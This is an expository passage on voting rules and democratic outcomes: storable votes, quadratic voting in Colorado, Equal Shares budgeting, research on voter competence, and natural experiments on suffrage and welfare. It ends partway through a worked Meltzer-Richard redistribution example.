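Under storable votes, each person gets as many votes as there are issues and can cast any number of them on any issue. Suppose five people vote on three issues, and the same two people disagree with the other three on all of them. Each member of the minority has a stake of 9 in the first issue and 1 in each of the others. Each member of the majority has a stake of 3 in every issue. Under majority rule, the majority wins all three issues, for a total gain of 27 units.

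If everyone has three storable votes, the minority can put all six of its votes on the first issue. If the majority spreads its nine votes evenly, the minority wins that issue by 6 to 3 and the majority wins the other two by 3 to 0. The total gain is now 18 + 9 + 9 = 36.

If the majority knew the minority's plan, it could still win every issue by putting seven votes on the first and one on each of the others. But the minority could then win a different issue by moving its votes there. Storable votes therefore give a persistent minority some chance of winning an issue. Vote trading can't do this, because someone who loses every vote has nothing that others would want to trade for.

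With many voters, each person does best to put all their votes on the issue they care about most. In 2008, Casella and Gelman therefore proposed a simpler version, in which each person casts one ordinary vote on every issue and adds one bonus vote to an issue of their choice. If there are four issues and stakes are spread evenly between 0 and 1, a person's average stake is 0.5 and their highest averages 0.8. The bonus vote raises the average stake behind each vote to (4 × 0.5 + 0.8)/5 = 0.56. In Casella and Gelman's model, this makes the expected gain over a coin toss 12% larger than under majority rule. The calculation assumes that people's stakes are independent and that neither side tends to care more.

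Casella, Gelman and Palfrey tested storable votes in the laboratory. The best strategy is hard to calculate because the value of a vote depends on where other people cast theirs. Subjects did not find it, but they cast more votes on issues that mattered more to them, and efficiency was very close to the theoretical prediction.

### Quadratic voting

In the original form of quadratic voting, people buy votes with money, and v votes cost v² units, so one vote costs 1 unit and ten cost 100. The organiser then shares the revenue among the voters.

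Suppose that a voter has a stake of u, measured in money, and believes that each extra vote raises the probability of winning by p. Buying v votes then has an expected net benefit of

p·u·v − v².

An extra vote is worth pu and adds about 2v to the cost. The voter therefore buys votes until 2v = pu, which gives v = pu/2. If p is the same for everyone, people buy votes in proportion to their stakes. If u is positive for people who prefer A and negative for people who prefer B, the vote total is

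(p/2)(u₁ + u₂ + … + uₙ).

A wins exactly when this sum is positive, which is when A gives the higher total utility. In the example where 51 people have stakes of 1 and 49 have stakes of 10, each minority voter buys ten times as many votes as each majority voter, so B wins by a ratio of 490 to 51.

Only a quadratic cost leads people to buy votes in proportion to their stake. If every vote had the same price, a voter who found the first one worth buying would find the thousandth just as worthwhile, so the people with the largest stakes would buy almost all the votes. If v votes cost v³, purchases would rise only with the square root of the stake, and large stakes would count for too little.

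In practice, p can't be exactly the same for everyone. But Lalley and Weyl (2014) proved in *Nash Equilibria for Quadratic Voting* that if people's stakes are drawn independently from a known distribution with an upper limit, the expected loss of welfare approaches zero as the electorate grows. When the two sides' expected total stakes are equal, everyone buys votes almost in proportion to their stake.

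The analysis is more complicated when one side, A, is expected to have the larger total stake. If A's supporters took victory for granted, they would buy very few votes, and one determined opponent could cheaply overturn the result. In equilibrium they buy enough votes that only an opponent whose stake is close to the maximum possible would find it worthwhile to overturn the result. Such an opponent would buy far more votes than the formula predicts, but the probability that the electorate contains one shrinks in proportion to 1/N, where N is the number of voters.

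Goeree and Zhang (2017) tested a similar rule in the laboratory. Casella and Macé report that it produced significantly more welfare than majority voting, although people with moderate stakes bid too much and people with extreme stakes bid too little. After using both rules, 90% of groups chose the new one.

### Wealth, collusion and misjudged influence

If voters pay with money, the rule measures willingness to pay, not utility. Suppose a rich voter and a poor voter have the same utility at stake, but an extra dollar is worth half as much to the rich voter. The rich voter will buy twice as many votes. Eric Posner and Glen Weyl, who proposed quadratic voting for democratic politics in *Voting Squared* (2015), argued that it should improve equity by giving proper weight to intense preferences. Casella and Macé object to building a link between wealth and political influence into an institution.

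The usual reply is to give everyone the same budget of credits to spend over several issues. A voter with 100 credits and stakes of 4 and 3 in two issues would cast 8 votes on the first and 6 on the second, which uses 8² + 6² = 100 credits. Votes are again proportional to stakes, but a voter with stakes of 40 and 30 would cast the same 8 and 6. Credits therefore show which issues matter most to each person, but not whether one person has more at stake overall than another. If there were only one issue, everyone would spend all their credits on it, and the result would be the same as majority rule.

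Score voting also lets people express intensity, by rating each option on a scale, but *Fixed-budget and Multiple-issue Quadratic Voting* (2024) points out that voters give up nothing by assigning high scores. A fixed budget at least limits how much they can exaggerate.

Another objection is that the quadratic cost rewards collusion. Suppose two voters agree on two issues but have different priorities. Each would spend 4 credits on their own priority, giving each issue 2 votes. If each spends 1 credit on each issue, both issues still get 2 votes, and each voter saves 2 credits. Weyl replied in 2017 that quadratic voting is less vulnerable to collusion than an older family of rules, which charge people according to how much their reports affect the decision. A secret ballot makes such deals harder to enforce, because neither voter can check how the other voted.

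People may also disagree about how much influence a vote has. Someone who thinks a vote is twice as likely to change the result will buy twice as many votes as another person with the same stake. If such errors are equally common among people with different stakes and on both sides, they should largely cancel out in a big electorate. If one side is more likely to expect a close result, it will have too much influence. Setting the price is also difficult, because some people may spend large sums if it is low, while a high price leads people to buy so few votes that motives other than changing the result may determine how many they buy.

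Casella and Macé suggest ordinary voters may overlook small differences in the value of successive votes and behave roughly as the simple formula predicts. They note that nobody has rigorously worked out the equilibrium when people spend credits on several issues, so how people actually behave matters a great deal.

Crowdfunding platforms use a related formula called quadratic funding, in which a project receives the square of the sum of the square roots of its contributions. A project receives $16 if four people give $1 each, but only $4 if one person gives $4. *Fair Decisions through Plurality* (2025) presents a modified formula and results from one such platform. The same modification can be applied to voting, because the number of votes a project gets under quadratic voting is the square root of the amount it would receive under quadratic funding.

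### Four California propositions

In *Democracy and Intensity of Preferences*, Casella and Sanchez (2017) tested storable votes and quadratic voting on real political questions. In May 2016, they recruited 647 Californians online to vote on four propositions that campaigners were preparing for that year's state ballot. These concerned bilingual education, reporting undocumented immigrants, teachers' tenure and public votes on large bond issues. Participants first voted normally and divided 100 points among the propositions according to importance. After data cleaning, 306 people remained in the group that received a bonus vote and 313 in the group that used a simplified form of quadratic voting.

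The second group could cast four votes with a weight of 1, three with a weight of 1.2, two with a weight of 1.5 or one with a weight of 2, each on a different proposition. The squared weights add up to between 4 and 4.5 in every case, so the options resemble different ways to use the same budget in quadratic voting. Forty per cent of participants chose the single vote with a weight of 2, compared with the 24% for whom it was the best choice in theory. In the other group, 74% cast their bonus vote on the proposition they had rated most important.

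Neither rule changed the outcome of any proposition. The closest vote was on the immigration measure, which failed by 136 votes to 130 under majority rule and by 124.6 to 124.4 under quadratic voting. To find out how often the rules might change an outcome, Casella and Sanchez simulated 10,000 electorates from each group by drawing participants at random. They measured welfare by the points people had assigned to the propositions they won. In the table, 0% is the expected result of tossing a coin and 100% is the best possible result. The figures are averages over several assumptions about how people use their votes.

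| Participants | Majority rule | Storable votes | Quadratic voting |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bonus-vote group | 71% | 85% | – |
| Quadratic group | 94% | – | 98% |
| Both groups combined | 89% | 94% | 97% |

A minority won at least one proposition in 35% of the simulations with storable votes and 30% of those with quadratic voting. When the simulations used participants' actual voting choices, welfare fell in 28% of the cases with a minority victory under storable votes and 36% under quadratic voting.

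Both rules did only modestly better than majority rule, which already achieved most of the possible gain, and the differences in average welfare were not statistically significant. Everyone had 100 points, so the welfare measure treats all participants as having the same total stake. It can't show how well the rules would work if the propositions mattered much more to some people than to others.

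### Quadratic voting in the Colorado legislature

In 2019, Democrats in the Colorado House of Representatives used quadratic voting to help decide which bills to fund. The Colorado Sun (2019) reported that more than 100 bills, costing over $120 million in total, were competing for about $40 million. The year before, each House Democrat had cast 15 votes for 15 different bills, but many bills received about the same number of votes and no clear priorities emerged. With quadratic voting, a bill on the gender pay gap came first and health care measures took five of the top ten places.

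Chris Hansen, the representative who organised the vote, said it gave a clearer picture of what members cared about, but acknowledged that many of the bills would have received funding anyway. Party leaders still had a large role in the final decisions and funded some low-ranked bills they considered essential. Two major proposals, on sports betting and taxpayer refunds, received few votes. Hansen thought members knew these would go ahead anyway and saved their votes for other bills. If so, a low total did not mean that members considered a bill unimportant.

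Senate Democrats ranked the bills instead that year. Rachel Zenzinger, who chaired the Senate's appropriations committee, found ranking more straightforward. The two chambers didn't use both methods on the same ballots, so their experience does not show which method chose better bills.

Legislators continued to use quadratic voting in later years. RadicalxChange, which ran the polls, reports in *Quadratic Voting in Colorado* that Democrats in both chambers used it from 2021 to 2023 and that Senate Republicans joined in 2022. State agencies also used it to set priorities. The legislature's polls were anonymous and non-binding, and the governor's office did not adopt all of the agencies' results.

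Hansen had defended the anonymity as a way to let members vote without political pressure, but it led to a lawsuit. In its *Order re: Determination of Questions of Law*, the Denver District Court (2024) accepted quadratic voting as a lawful way to set priorities but held that using anonymous ballots violated the state's open meetings law. The Colorado Sun explained that Democrats could continue only if they made each member's votes public. They adopted a different process that April, according to Goodland's *The votes are in and here's what Colorado lawmakers want to spend money on*. The ruling doesn't create the same problem for public elections, because ordinary citizens don't have to answer to constituents and so can vote in secret.

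### Participatory budgets and the Method of Equal Shares

In participatory budgeting, residents vote on how to spend part of a public budget. Many cities use a "greedy" rule, which funds projects in order of popularity, skipping any that the remaining money can't cover. The Method of Equal Shares instead gives every voter an equal share of the money in a virtual account. A project can go ahead only if its supporters have enough in their accounts to pay for it. The method repeatedly chooses the project that costs its supporters least for the satisfaction it gives them, and they split the cost as equally as their accounts allow.

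Suppose 100 residents have $100,000 to spend on projects that cost $20,000 each. Sixty residents support only the five projects in the north of the city, and forty support only the five in the south. The greedy rule funds all five northern projects, since each has 60 votes. Equal Shares gives each resident $1,000 to spend. A northern project costs each of its supporters about $333 and a southern one $500, so the northern supporters can afford three projects and the southern supporters two.

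If residents gain 1 unit of welfare from each funded project they support, the greedy rule does better, with a total of 60 × 5 = 300 units against 60 × 3 + 40 × 2 = 260 for Equal Shares. But Equal Shares may produce more welfare if each additional project matters less to a resident. For example, if a resident's welfare is the square root of the number of funded projects they support, the totals are about 134 for the greedy rule and 160 for Equal Shares. A prioritarian could also favour Equal Shares, because the residents of the south get nothing under the greedy rule.

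In 2023, the Swiss city of Aarau used Equal Shares to decide which of 33 proposed projects to fund from a budget of 50,000 Swiss francs. Residents could distribute points among the projects, so their ballots partly recorded how much they cared about each one. *Fair Voting Methods as a Catalyst for Democratic Resilience* (2025) reports that 1,703 people voted. Equal Shares funded 17 projects, whereas the greedy rule would have funded 7 costlier ones, according to *Designing Digital Voting Systems for Citizens* (2023). Every district received some of the money, which would not have happened under the greedy rule.

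*The New Mathematics of Democracy* (2026) reports that Equal Shares left 18% of voters in Wieliczka, Poland, with none of the projects they had approved, compared with 28% under the greedy rule. Cities in Poland, Switzerland and the Netherlands used the method between 2023 and 2025.

Equal Shares can leave money unspent when no project's supporters have enough left to pay for it. *Evaluation of Project Performance in Participatory Budgeting* (2023) describes how Wieliczka handled this. The city repeatedly added one unit of currency to every account and reran the method, stopping when no other project would fit within the real budget. If the total cost went over the budget first, the city used the previous result. *Streamlining Equal Shares* (2025) proposes a more efficient way to use up the money and cites research in which voters consistently considered the results of Equal Shares fairer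 than those of the greedy rule.

A 2025 trial combined the method with discussion. *Komitee Equal Shares* (2025) describes how 38 residents evaluated 121 cultural proposals and divided 378,901 Swiss francs among 43 of them. Each participant had an equal budget for their own preferences. Participants also worked in groups that assessed proposals in eight areas of public benefit, and each area's budget reflected how important the participants considered it. The panel could therefore record personal preferences and judgements about public value separately, whereas an ordinary ballot mixes the two.

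Equal Shares can exclude some very popular projects. In the example above, two northern projects with 60 supporters lose to southern projects with 40. *Fair Voting Outcomes with Impact and Novelty Compromises?* (2024) found that in records of real elections, Equal Shares often dropped projects that were among the four most popular and that the greedy rule would have funded. The overall loss may be small, however. Nelissen (2023), in *An Empirical Analysis of Participatory Budgeting in Amsterdam*, recalculated the results of 35 budgets in that city and found that Equal Shares was fairer by every measure studied, with only a small reduction in total voter satisfaction. But people might have voted differently if they had known that the city would use Equal Shares.

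## Surveys and ballot data on what voters know and want

Storable votes, quadratic voting and the Method of Equal Shares combine votes in different ways, but none can correct votes based on mistaken beliefs. The conclusions of the jury theorems depend on how often voters are right and whether they tend to make the same mistakes. Judging a result also requires some idea of whether people voted in their own interest or in everyone's.

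Voters' competence is hard to measure because researchers have to know the right answers first. Williams (2025), in *Does this democracy work?*, compares the problem to checking an early thermometer. Chemists needed an accurate thermometer to measure the temperature of water, but they needed to know the temperature to check the thermometer. Similarly, we would need to know which side of a disputed vote was right to tell whether the voters were reliable, but we would need reliable voters to know that.

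### Questions with known answers

One way to test whether groups judge better than individuals is to ask questions with known answers. Nicholas Miller, who had extended the jury theorem to voters with conflicting interests, did this in 1996 with a large number of multiple-choice tests. In every test, the group's collective answers scored substantially higher than the average individual's.

A group can do this even if most of its members get some questions wrong. In the earlier example of sound and misleading evidence, a single voter was right 56% of the time, while the majority vote of a very large group was right 80% of the time.

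Miller found a similar pattern when respondents to the American National Election Studies, a long-running survey series, said where the presidential candidates stood on political issues. Miller also used the surveys to test cases where voters' interests conflict. For each issue, Miller simulated a referendum, in which people voted for the policy they preferred, and an election, in which they voted for the candidate they believed shared their view. Many individuals were wrong about the candidates' positions, but the election results were usually close to the referendum results.

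Mistakes on the two sides partly offset each other, as in Miller's model of conflicting interests. But a voter who knows where the candidates stand on a tax may still be wrong about what the tax would do, and Miller's tests do not measure this second kind of mistake.

### Votes measured against the voter's own values

Researchers have also studied whether people vote in line with their own values. In 1997, the political scientists Richard Lau and David Redlawsk defined a correct vote as the one a person would have cast with full information. They held a mock presidential primary in a laboratory, then gave participants full information about two of the candidates. About two-thirds kept their original choice.

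Ordinary surveys can't repeat this procedure, so Lau and Redlawsk also devised a way to estimate whether a voter chose correctly. *An Exploration of Correct Voting in Recent U.S. Presidential Elections* (Lau, Andersen and Redlawsk, 2008) applied it to the national surveys. The estimate combines a voter's party, policy views and other political opinions, gives more weight to the issues that matter to that voter, and relies on experts to judge where the candidates stand. An update quoted in National Review found that, on average across nine presidential elections, a little over three-quarters of voters chose correctly.

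That is well above the 50% expected from coin tosses between two candidates. The figure is approximate, because the estimate matched participants' own verdicts only about 74% of the time in the original experiments. Lau and colleagues found that competence depends on the election as well as the voter. People were more likely to vote correctly when the candidates were ideologically far apart, and less likely when there were more than two serious candidates.

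Even if three-quarters of votes are correct, the wrong candidate can win when one side's supporters make more mistakes than the other's, and in a close race a small difference is enough. Suppose that with full information 52% of voters would choose candidate A and 48% would choose B. If 27% of A's natural supporters mistakenly vote for B and 23% of B's mistakenly vote for A, A gets 49% and loses.

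Sean Richey looked for such a difference in *Random and Systematic Error in Voting in Presidential Elections* (2013), which covers the elections from 1972 to 2004. Incorrect votes favoured Republican candidates, and more so when Republicans had a larger campaign spending advantage. Richey concluded that the skew put the wrong candidate in office after three of the nine elections. This conclusion depends heavily on how incorrect votes are identified. If the survey questions or expert judgements lean slightly towards one party, many sensible votes for the other party will look like mistakes.

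### Why shared mistakes do not cancel out

The "miracle of aggregation" cancels out only random mistakes, because a bias that voters share does not shrink as their number grows. If 20% of voters know nothing about two candidates and 60% of those voters pick the worse one because the name sounds familiar, the better candidate needs more than 52.5% of the informed vote to win.

The order of names on a ballot can tilt voters toward the same candidate. Miller and Krosnick (1998) found that candidates gained an average of 2.5% from being listed first. The effect was stronger in races with little publicity or no party labels, and in counties where voters knew less about politics. An effect of this size could change the result of a close race but would not overturn most wide victories. Morton, Piovesan and Tyran (2019) used theory and an experiment to study the "dark side" of voting, which can arise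 when voters are more likely to be wrong than right.

The economist Bryan Caplan argued in a 2007 book that the public shares many mistakes about economics. He used a 1996 survey in which 1,510 members of the American public and 250 economists answered the same questions. In one set of questions, they rated possible causes as a major reason, a minor reason or no reason why the economy was not doing better. The public was much more likely than the economists to blame the economy's performance on technology displacing workers. Caplan concluded that people tend to underestimate the benefits of markets and foreign trade, value jobs over production, and think the economy is doing worse than it is.

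The public and the economists disagree in a consistent direction, but the comparison shows that the public is mistaken only if the economists are right. Economists are richer than average and have more secure jobs, so they might favour policies that suit people like themselves. Caplan adjusted for income, job security and political ideology, among other things, and most of the gap remained. Simple self-interest therefore doesn't explain most of the gap, but economists may have learned errors in their training, or people with certain views may be more likely to become economists.

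### Simulating a better-informed public

Some political scientists have estimated what the public would think if it knew more, rather than treating experts as the standard. They start with a survey that includes a political knowledge quiz and estimate how knowledge relates to opinion among people of each age, income, race and so on. They then predict what each respondent would think if they had a top score but were otherwise the same, and add up the predictions.

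In this invented example, half the public has a low income and half a high one, and the survey asks about a welfare programme.

| Income group | Well informed | Support among the well informed | Support among others | Actual support | Simulated support |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Low | 20% | 70% | 50% | 54% | 70% |
| High | 60% | 40% | 50% | 44% | 40% |
| Everyone | 40% | – | – | 49% | 55% |

The programme falls just short of a majority in the survey but has one in the simulation. The uninformed people in the table split evenly, so their answers cancel out, as the optimistic argument requires. But most low-income people are uninformed, so we can learn little from their answers about what their group would want if it knew more. The informed members of the high-income group have more influence on the total.

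Scott Althaus described this mechanism in *Opinion Polls, Information Effects and Political Equality* (1996). Ill-informed people more often say they have no opinion, and the answers they do give are more random. Because well-informed people tend to be affluent, surveys can overstate support for conservative economic policies. In surveys from 1988 and 1992, Althaus found that a lack of knowledge made the public look more progressive on some issues and more conservative on others.

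Larry Bartels applied the method to votes in the six presidential elections from 1972 to 1992. The average voter's probability of choosing a given candidate differed by about 10 percentage points from what it would have been with full information. Many, but not all, of these differences cancelled out across the electorate. Incumbent presidents did almost 5 points better than they would have with a fully informed electorate, and Democratic candidates almost 2 points better.

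Bartels found that ignorance helped Democrats, while Richey found that incorrect votes helped Republicans. The studies cover overlapping periods but judge votes by different standards. Bartels compared voters with better-informed people like them, whereas Richey compared their votes with their own stated values. Both found that voters' errors do not fully cancel out, but together they give little reason to be confident about which party benefits.

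The main objection to the simulations is that informed and uninformed people may differ in ways that surveys do not measure. People who enjoy politics may know more and also hold different values. If so, teaching everyone else the facts would not give them the same opinions as people who enjoy politics. Althaus (2010), in *The Structure and Causes of Information Effects*, also notes that information effects vary from question to question, even though each person's general knowledge is the same throughout a survey.

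A top score on a quiz is also far from full information. *Collective Preferences in Democratic Politics* quotes the political scientist Jane Mansbridge's definition of people's interests as what they would prefer if they had perfect information, including what they would learn by living with the consequences of each choice. No simulation comes close to modeling voters with that much information.

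In 2001, Martin Gilens gave randomly chosen survey respondents a fact relevant to a policy, such as the recent fall in the crime rate or the small share of the federal budget that goes to foreign aid. The facts changed people's opinions about the policies, and because Gilens assigned the facts at random, unmeasured differences in interest or personality can't explain the change. The effects were largest among people with the most general political knowledge, so a person can do well on a political quiz and still lack the facts that matter for a particular decision. But the experiment measured opinions just after people learned one fact, without the competing claims they would hear in a campaign.

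Uninformed people can stay at home in an election, unlike in an opinion survey. McMurray (2010), in *Empirical Evidence of Strategic Voter Abstention*, found that Americans were more likely to vote if they were well informed, and less likely to vote if other people in their state were well informed. The theory of the swing voter's curse predicts this, since people have more reason to leave a decision to others who know more. The evidence is indirect, because McMurray used traits such as education and age as proxies for information, and these traits may affect turnout for other reasons.

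### What a vote share reveals about competence

An election result contains some information about how competent the voters were. Goodin and Estlund (2004), in *The persuasiveness of democratic majorities*, reverse the usual reasoning of the jury theorem. If many independent voters each have a 60% chance of being right, about 60% of them will vote for the correct option. So when a vote splits 60 to 40, the voters' average chance of being right must be about 60% if the majority is right, or about 40% if it is wrong.

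The same method works with more options. Suppose one of twelve options gets 12% of the vote and the others get 8% each. Average competence is then 12% if the winner is the correct option and 8% if it isn't, which seems low either way. But if voters chose between the winner and any one of the others, and split in the same proportion, the result would be 60 to 40.

A 70–30 vote can't by itself show whether voters are right 70% or 30% of the time. Goodin and Estlund suggest that people who normally trust what others tell them could extend this trust to voters. They would then find a 70–30 majority more persuasive than a 51–49 one, because it is harder to believe that voters are right only 30% of the time than 49% of the time. In Condorcet's model, by contrast, both majorities are almost certain to be right in a large electorate, as long as the average voter is more likely to be right than wrong.

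Sometimes a lopsided vote doesn't reflect how likely each voter was to be right. In 1964, about 98% of the US senators who voted supported the Gulf of Tonkin resolution, which authorised military action in Vietnam. Goodin and Estlund doubt that politicians have a 98% chance of being right about anything, or a 98% chance of being wrong. They think it more likely that the senators all relied on President Johnson's false account of events. Similarly, if a racially charged measure passes by 90 to 10 in an electorate that is 90% white and 10% black, the split probably reflects race rather than competence.

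When voters rely on the same evidence, it is harder to infer the right answer from the vote, even when nobody lies. In the earlier example of shared evidence, voters were right 60% of the time when the evidence was sound and 40% of the time when it was misleading, so a 60–40 vote could mean that the majority is right or that it is wrong. If evidence is sound in 80% of decisions, the majority has an 80% chance of being right, but someone has to estimate that 80% from information other than the vote. If people vote for their own interests, a 60–40 result may show only that more people expect to gain from one option.

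In the 2016 referendum, Britain voted to leave the European Union by 52 to 48 percent. Goodin and Spiekermann, in *An epistemic theory of democracy* (2018), suggest that campaign lies may have led voters to the wrong decision. Williams replies that the lies may have changed too few votes to affect the result, or may have offset other mistakes. Evidence that many people believed a false claim is a reason to doubt the result, but it does not establish which option was better.

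### Whether votes reward economic growth

Voters disagree about many goals, but almost all want the economy to grow. So Berger and Sales (2019), in *Testing Epistemic Democracy's Claims for Majority Rule*, asked whether presidential elections favour the candidate who is better for growth. They used national survey data and measured growth by the annual change in real disposable income, which is income after tax, adjusted for inflation.

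Each extra percentage point of growth raised the odds that a person voted for the incumbent party by about 20%, after adjusting for party loyalty, race and personal finances. The link almost disappeared once the analysis included people's beliefs about the economy, which suggests that growth affects votes by changing those beliefs. In every group that Berger and Sales examined, people were more likely to think the economy had improved when growth was higher.

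They also estimated that if voters had held the same average view of the economy in every election, the popular vote would have gone the other way in 1980, 1992, 2000, 2008 and 2016. Elsewhere they estimated that three to eight elections might have changed. These estimates rest on only ten elections since 1980, so they have few growth figures from which to measure the effect.

Voters seem to recognise whether the economy did well under the incumbent. The study does not directly test whether they can answer the harder question of whether the incumbent would manage the economy better than the challenger. Berger and Sales point out that income growth in one year helps predict growth in the next, but it may persist whoever wins. Williams adds that the better candidate for growth may not be the better candidate overall, so someone can vote competently on the economy and still choose badly.

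The study offers an answer to Caplan. Voters can notice whether incomes have risen without understanding how trade or technology affects wages, so they can reward good results even if they are wrong about the causes. This helps less with new policies, which have no results yet.

### Voting for oneself or for everyone

In the same data, people who thought the national economy had improved over the past year had about three times the odds of voting for the incumbent party as people who thought it had stayed the same. For people whose own finances had improved, the odds were only about 1.2 times as high. Voters seem to care more about the country's economy than about their own recent fortunes, but a selfish voter might also watch the national economy for signs of how their own finances will change.

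In *The Common Good and Voter Polarization*, Kendall and Matsusaka (2025) tried to separate the two motives using polls on California ballot propositions from 1986 to 2020. The polls, taken shortly before the elections, recorded how 31,007 people intended to vote on 168 propositions. Propositions suit this purpose because each concerns a single law, whereas a vote for a candidate covers many issues at once.

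Their example is a measure that would raise property taxes to pay for flood defences. A voter might consider their own tax bill and the risk to their own home, or the value of protecting the community. In the model, a voter's utility from a policy k is

−(k − θ)² + w·V(k).

The first part depends on the distance between the policy and the voter's ideal point, θ, on a left-right scale. The second part, V(k), is the common good, which has the same value for everyone. Each voter gives it a weight, w. Voters have some information about which option is better for the common good, but they don't know for certain.

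If w is zero, people vote for whichever option is closer to their ideal point, so the electorate divides at the midpoint between the proposal and the current law. If voters on the left and right both favour a measure, either the midpoint is so far to one side that most people are closer to the proposal, or people believe the measure is good for everybody.

Votes alone aren't enough to distinguish these explanations, so Kendall and Matsusaka assume that midpoints near the political centre are more common than extreme ones. If the current law is extreme, most people who want to change it will want to move it towards the centre or beyond, which puts the midpoint nearer the centre. When opinion across the spectrum moves together more than plausible midpoints can explain, Kendall and Matsusaka attribute the movement to the common good.

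An estimated 74% of voters gave the common good substantial weight. An earlier draft of the paper gave a range of 46% to 87%, according to the abstract published on Election Law Blog. Removing the common good from the model would change the average voter's probability of supporting a measure as much as moving that voter 63% of the way from the median Democrat to the median Republican. It would also change the result of about 13% of the propositions.

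Voters seemed especially likely to see the common good in bonds for clean water and schools, and less likely to see it in tax measures or in propositions on which businesses had spent heavily. These differences are plausible, but they are based on few propositions, including only seven water bonds.

The 74% measures how far voters respond to something they believe they have in common, whether they care about other people or only about themselves. It is not the share of voters who are altruistic. If everyone in a town faced the same risk of flooding and voted for flood defences to protect their own homes, their votes would count as concern for the common good in the model.

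The size of the effect also depends on the assumptions. The average weight is 0.68 in the main model, but it falls to 0.14 if all supporters of a party receive the same information, and to 0.10 if proposers consider a measure's chance of passing when they choose it. Both versions fit the data less well than the main model, and the weight stays above zero in every version tested.

An emotional advertisement could also move voters of all parties in the same direction, which would look like concern for the common good. Kendall and Matsusaka checked this by separately examining people who had not heard of a proposition before the poll. Their votes moved together in the same way, so campaigning can't be the whole explanation. But people may share a mistaken belief before any campaign begins, and the model measures what voters think is good for everyone, whether or not they are right.

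## Natural experiments and cross-country comparisons of democracy's effects

Surveys and ballot data show what voters believe and want, but not whether their decisions leave people better off. To find that out, researchers have to estimate what would have happened in the same place without those votes. They can sometimes do this with natural experiments, such as when a law or a shortage of equipment gives some people an effective vote earlier than others for reasons that have little to do with the outcome under study. Comparisons of whole countries cover much bigger changes, but democracy's effect is harder to isolate in them because countries seldom become democratic for reasons unrelated to their prospects.

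### Giving more people an effective vote

Before the Nineteenth Amendment gave American women the vote nationwide in 1920, 29 of the 48 states had let them vote in at least some elections. Grant Miller's *Women's Suffrage, Political Responsiveness, and Child Survival in American History* (2008) uses the different dates to study child deaths. It compares the change in deaths in states that had just enfranchised women with the change in other states in the same years, after allowing for each state's own trend. Child mortality fell by 8% to 15% after women gained the vote, or about 20,000 fewer deaths a year nationwide.

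Scientists had recently learned that boiling milk and washing hands could prevent many infections. After women gained the vote, legislators changed how they voted almost at once, and local governments spent much more on public health, including door-to-door hygiene campaigns. The only deaths that fell were those from childhood infections that hygiene can prevent. Some politicians acted before they knew how women would vote. Miller quotes a historian who attributes a large federal child-health programme of 1921 mainly to legislators' fear of punishment at the polls.

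The main threat to this estimate is that the women's organisations that campaigned for suffrage also campaigned for hygiene, so deaths might have fallen anyway. But child mortality was not falling unusually fast just before the laws changed, and the effect was similar in states that chose women's suffrage and states that had to accept it under the federal amendment. Any other cause would have to have arrived in each state at the same time as the vote.

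Many poorer Brazilians had the right to vote but struggled to cast a valid ballot. Until the late 1990s, voters for a state legislature had to write a candidate's name or five-digit number on a paper ballot, yet 23% of adults could not read or write a simple note. Officials discarded about a quarter of the votes as blank or invalid. A new electronic machine showed the candidate's photograph and warned voters about errors. Because machines were scarce in 1998, only municipalities with more than 40,500 registered voters received them, with a few exceptions.

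*Voting Technology, Political Responsiveness, and Infant Health* (Fujiwara, 2015) compared municipalities just above and just below this cutoff. They had similar incomes, literacy and turnout, but the machines raised the share of valid votes by about 12 percentage points. The increase was about 15 points where illiteracy was above the median and 9 points elsewhere. The two groups showed no such gap in 1994, when everyone used paper, or in 2002, when everyone used machines.

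Fujiwara wanted to study health budgets set by state governments, so the second part of the analysis compares the 27 states. Suppose that 80% of voters in one state live in municipalities above the cutoff, and 20% in another. The first state gets most of its machines in 1998 and the second in 2002. If the machines raise health spending, it should grow faster in the first state after 1998 and faster in the second after 2002. Spending followed this pattern. A complete switch to machines raised the share of state budgets spent on health by 3.4 percentage points over eight years, from an average of about 10%.

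Poorer Brazilians rely more on public health care, so this change favoured the people whose votes had gone uncounted. Among mothers who had not completed primary school, the share of babies with low birth weight fell by about half a percentage point, from an average of 7.7%. The share with at least seven prenatal visits rose by about 7 points, although that estimate is imprecise. Fujiwara found no clear change among more educated mothers.

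Another influence could explain these results only if it favoured one group of states after 1998 and the other after 2002. Municipal health budgets, which followed a different election calendar, show no such reversal. Neither do poverty or national income by state. It is harder to establish whether total welfare rose. Total state spending did not clearly change, and the extra money for health seems to have come from a category called "administration and planning". Fujiwara acknowledges that losses in areas the data do not cover could offset the health gains.

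The Voting Rights Act of 1965 removed the literacy tests that seven of the eleven southern US states used to keep Black citizens from registering. Average Black registration in those seven states rose from about 34% in 1964 to 57% in 1968, while in the other southern states it rose from 60% to 71%. In *Valuing the Vote*, Cascio and Washington (2012) examined whether places with more Black residents then received more state money.

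They make three comparisons at once: before and after the Act, between counties with larger and smaller Black populations, and between states with and without the tests. Ending the tests raised state transfers per person by about 5% over the next decade and a half for every additional ten percentage points in a county's Black population share. A county that was 40% Black therefore gained about 15% more than one that was 10% Black, beyond any such difference in the comparison states. The average county in a state that had used the tests gained 12.4%. The published version, *Valuing the Vote* (2014), confirms that both turnout and transfers rose more in these counties.

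The estimates changed little when Cascio and Washington allowed for school desegregation and Black political activism, which could have had similar effects. The transfers do not seem to have gone mainly to white residents of each county, since most of the money was for schools and school enrolment among Black teenagers rose in the same places. The South had no Black governors in these years and few Black state legislators, so the money was redirected mainly because white politicians now had a reason to compete for Black votes.

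These studies show that governments provide more for people once their votes count. The fall in child deaths is the strongest evidence of a gain in welfare, because few people could have wanted more children to die. State transfers are harder to judge, because money sent to one county is unavailable to others, and the data do not measure how much each dollar was worth to the people who gained or lost it.

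### The Meltzer-Richard model of redistribution

In 1981, Allan Meltzer and Scott Richard published the standard explanation of why a wider franchise should lead to more redistribution. In their model, which Agranov and Palfrey tested in the laboratory, everyone pays the same tax rate and gets an equal share of the revenue.

Suppose that five people earn 10, 20, 30, 40 and 100 thousand dollars. The mean is 40 and the median is 30. A tax at rate t would raise 40t thousand per person, but to keep the arithmetic simple, suppose that incomes stay fixed and a fraction t/2 of the revenue is wasted. This waste stands in for the work that taxes discourage. A person who earns y then ends up with

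y(1 − t) + 40t(1 − t/2).

This is largest when t = 1 − y/40, or at a rate of zero for anyone who earns the mean or more.

| Income before tax | Preferred tax rate | Income with a 25% tax |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | 75% | 16.25 |
| 20 | 50% | 23.75 |
| 30 | 25% | 31.25 |
| 40 | 0% | 38.75 |
| 100 | 0% | 83.75 |
| Total: 200 | – | Total: 193.75 |

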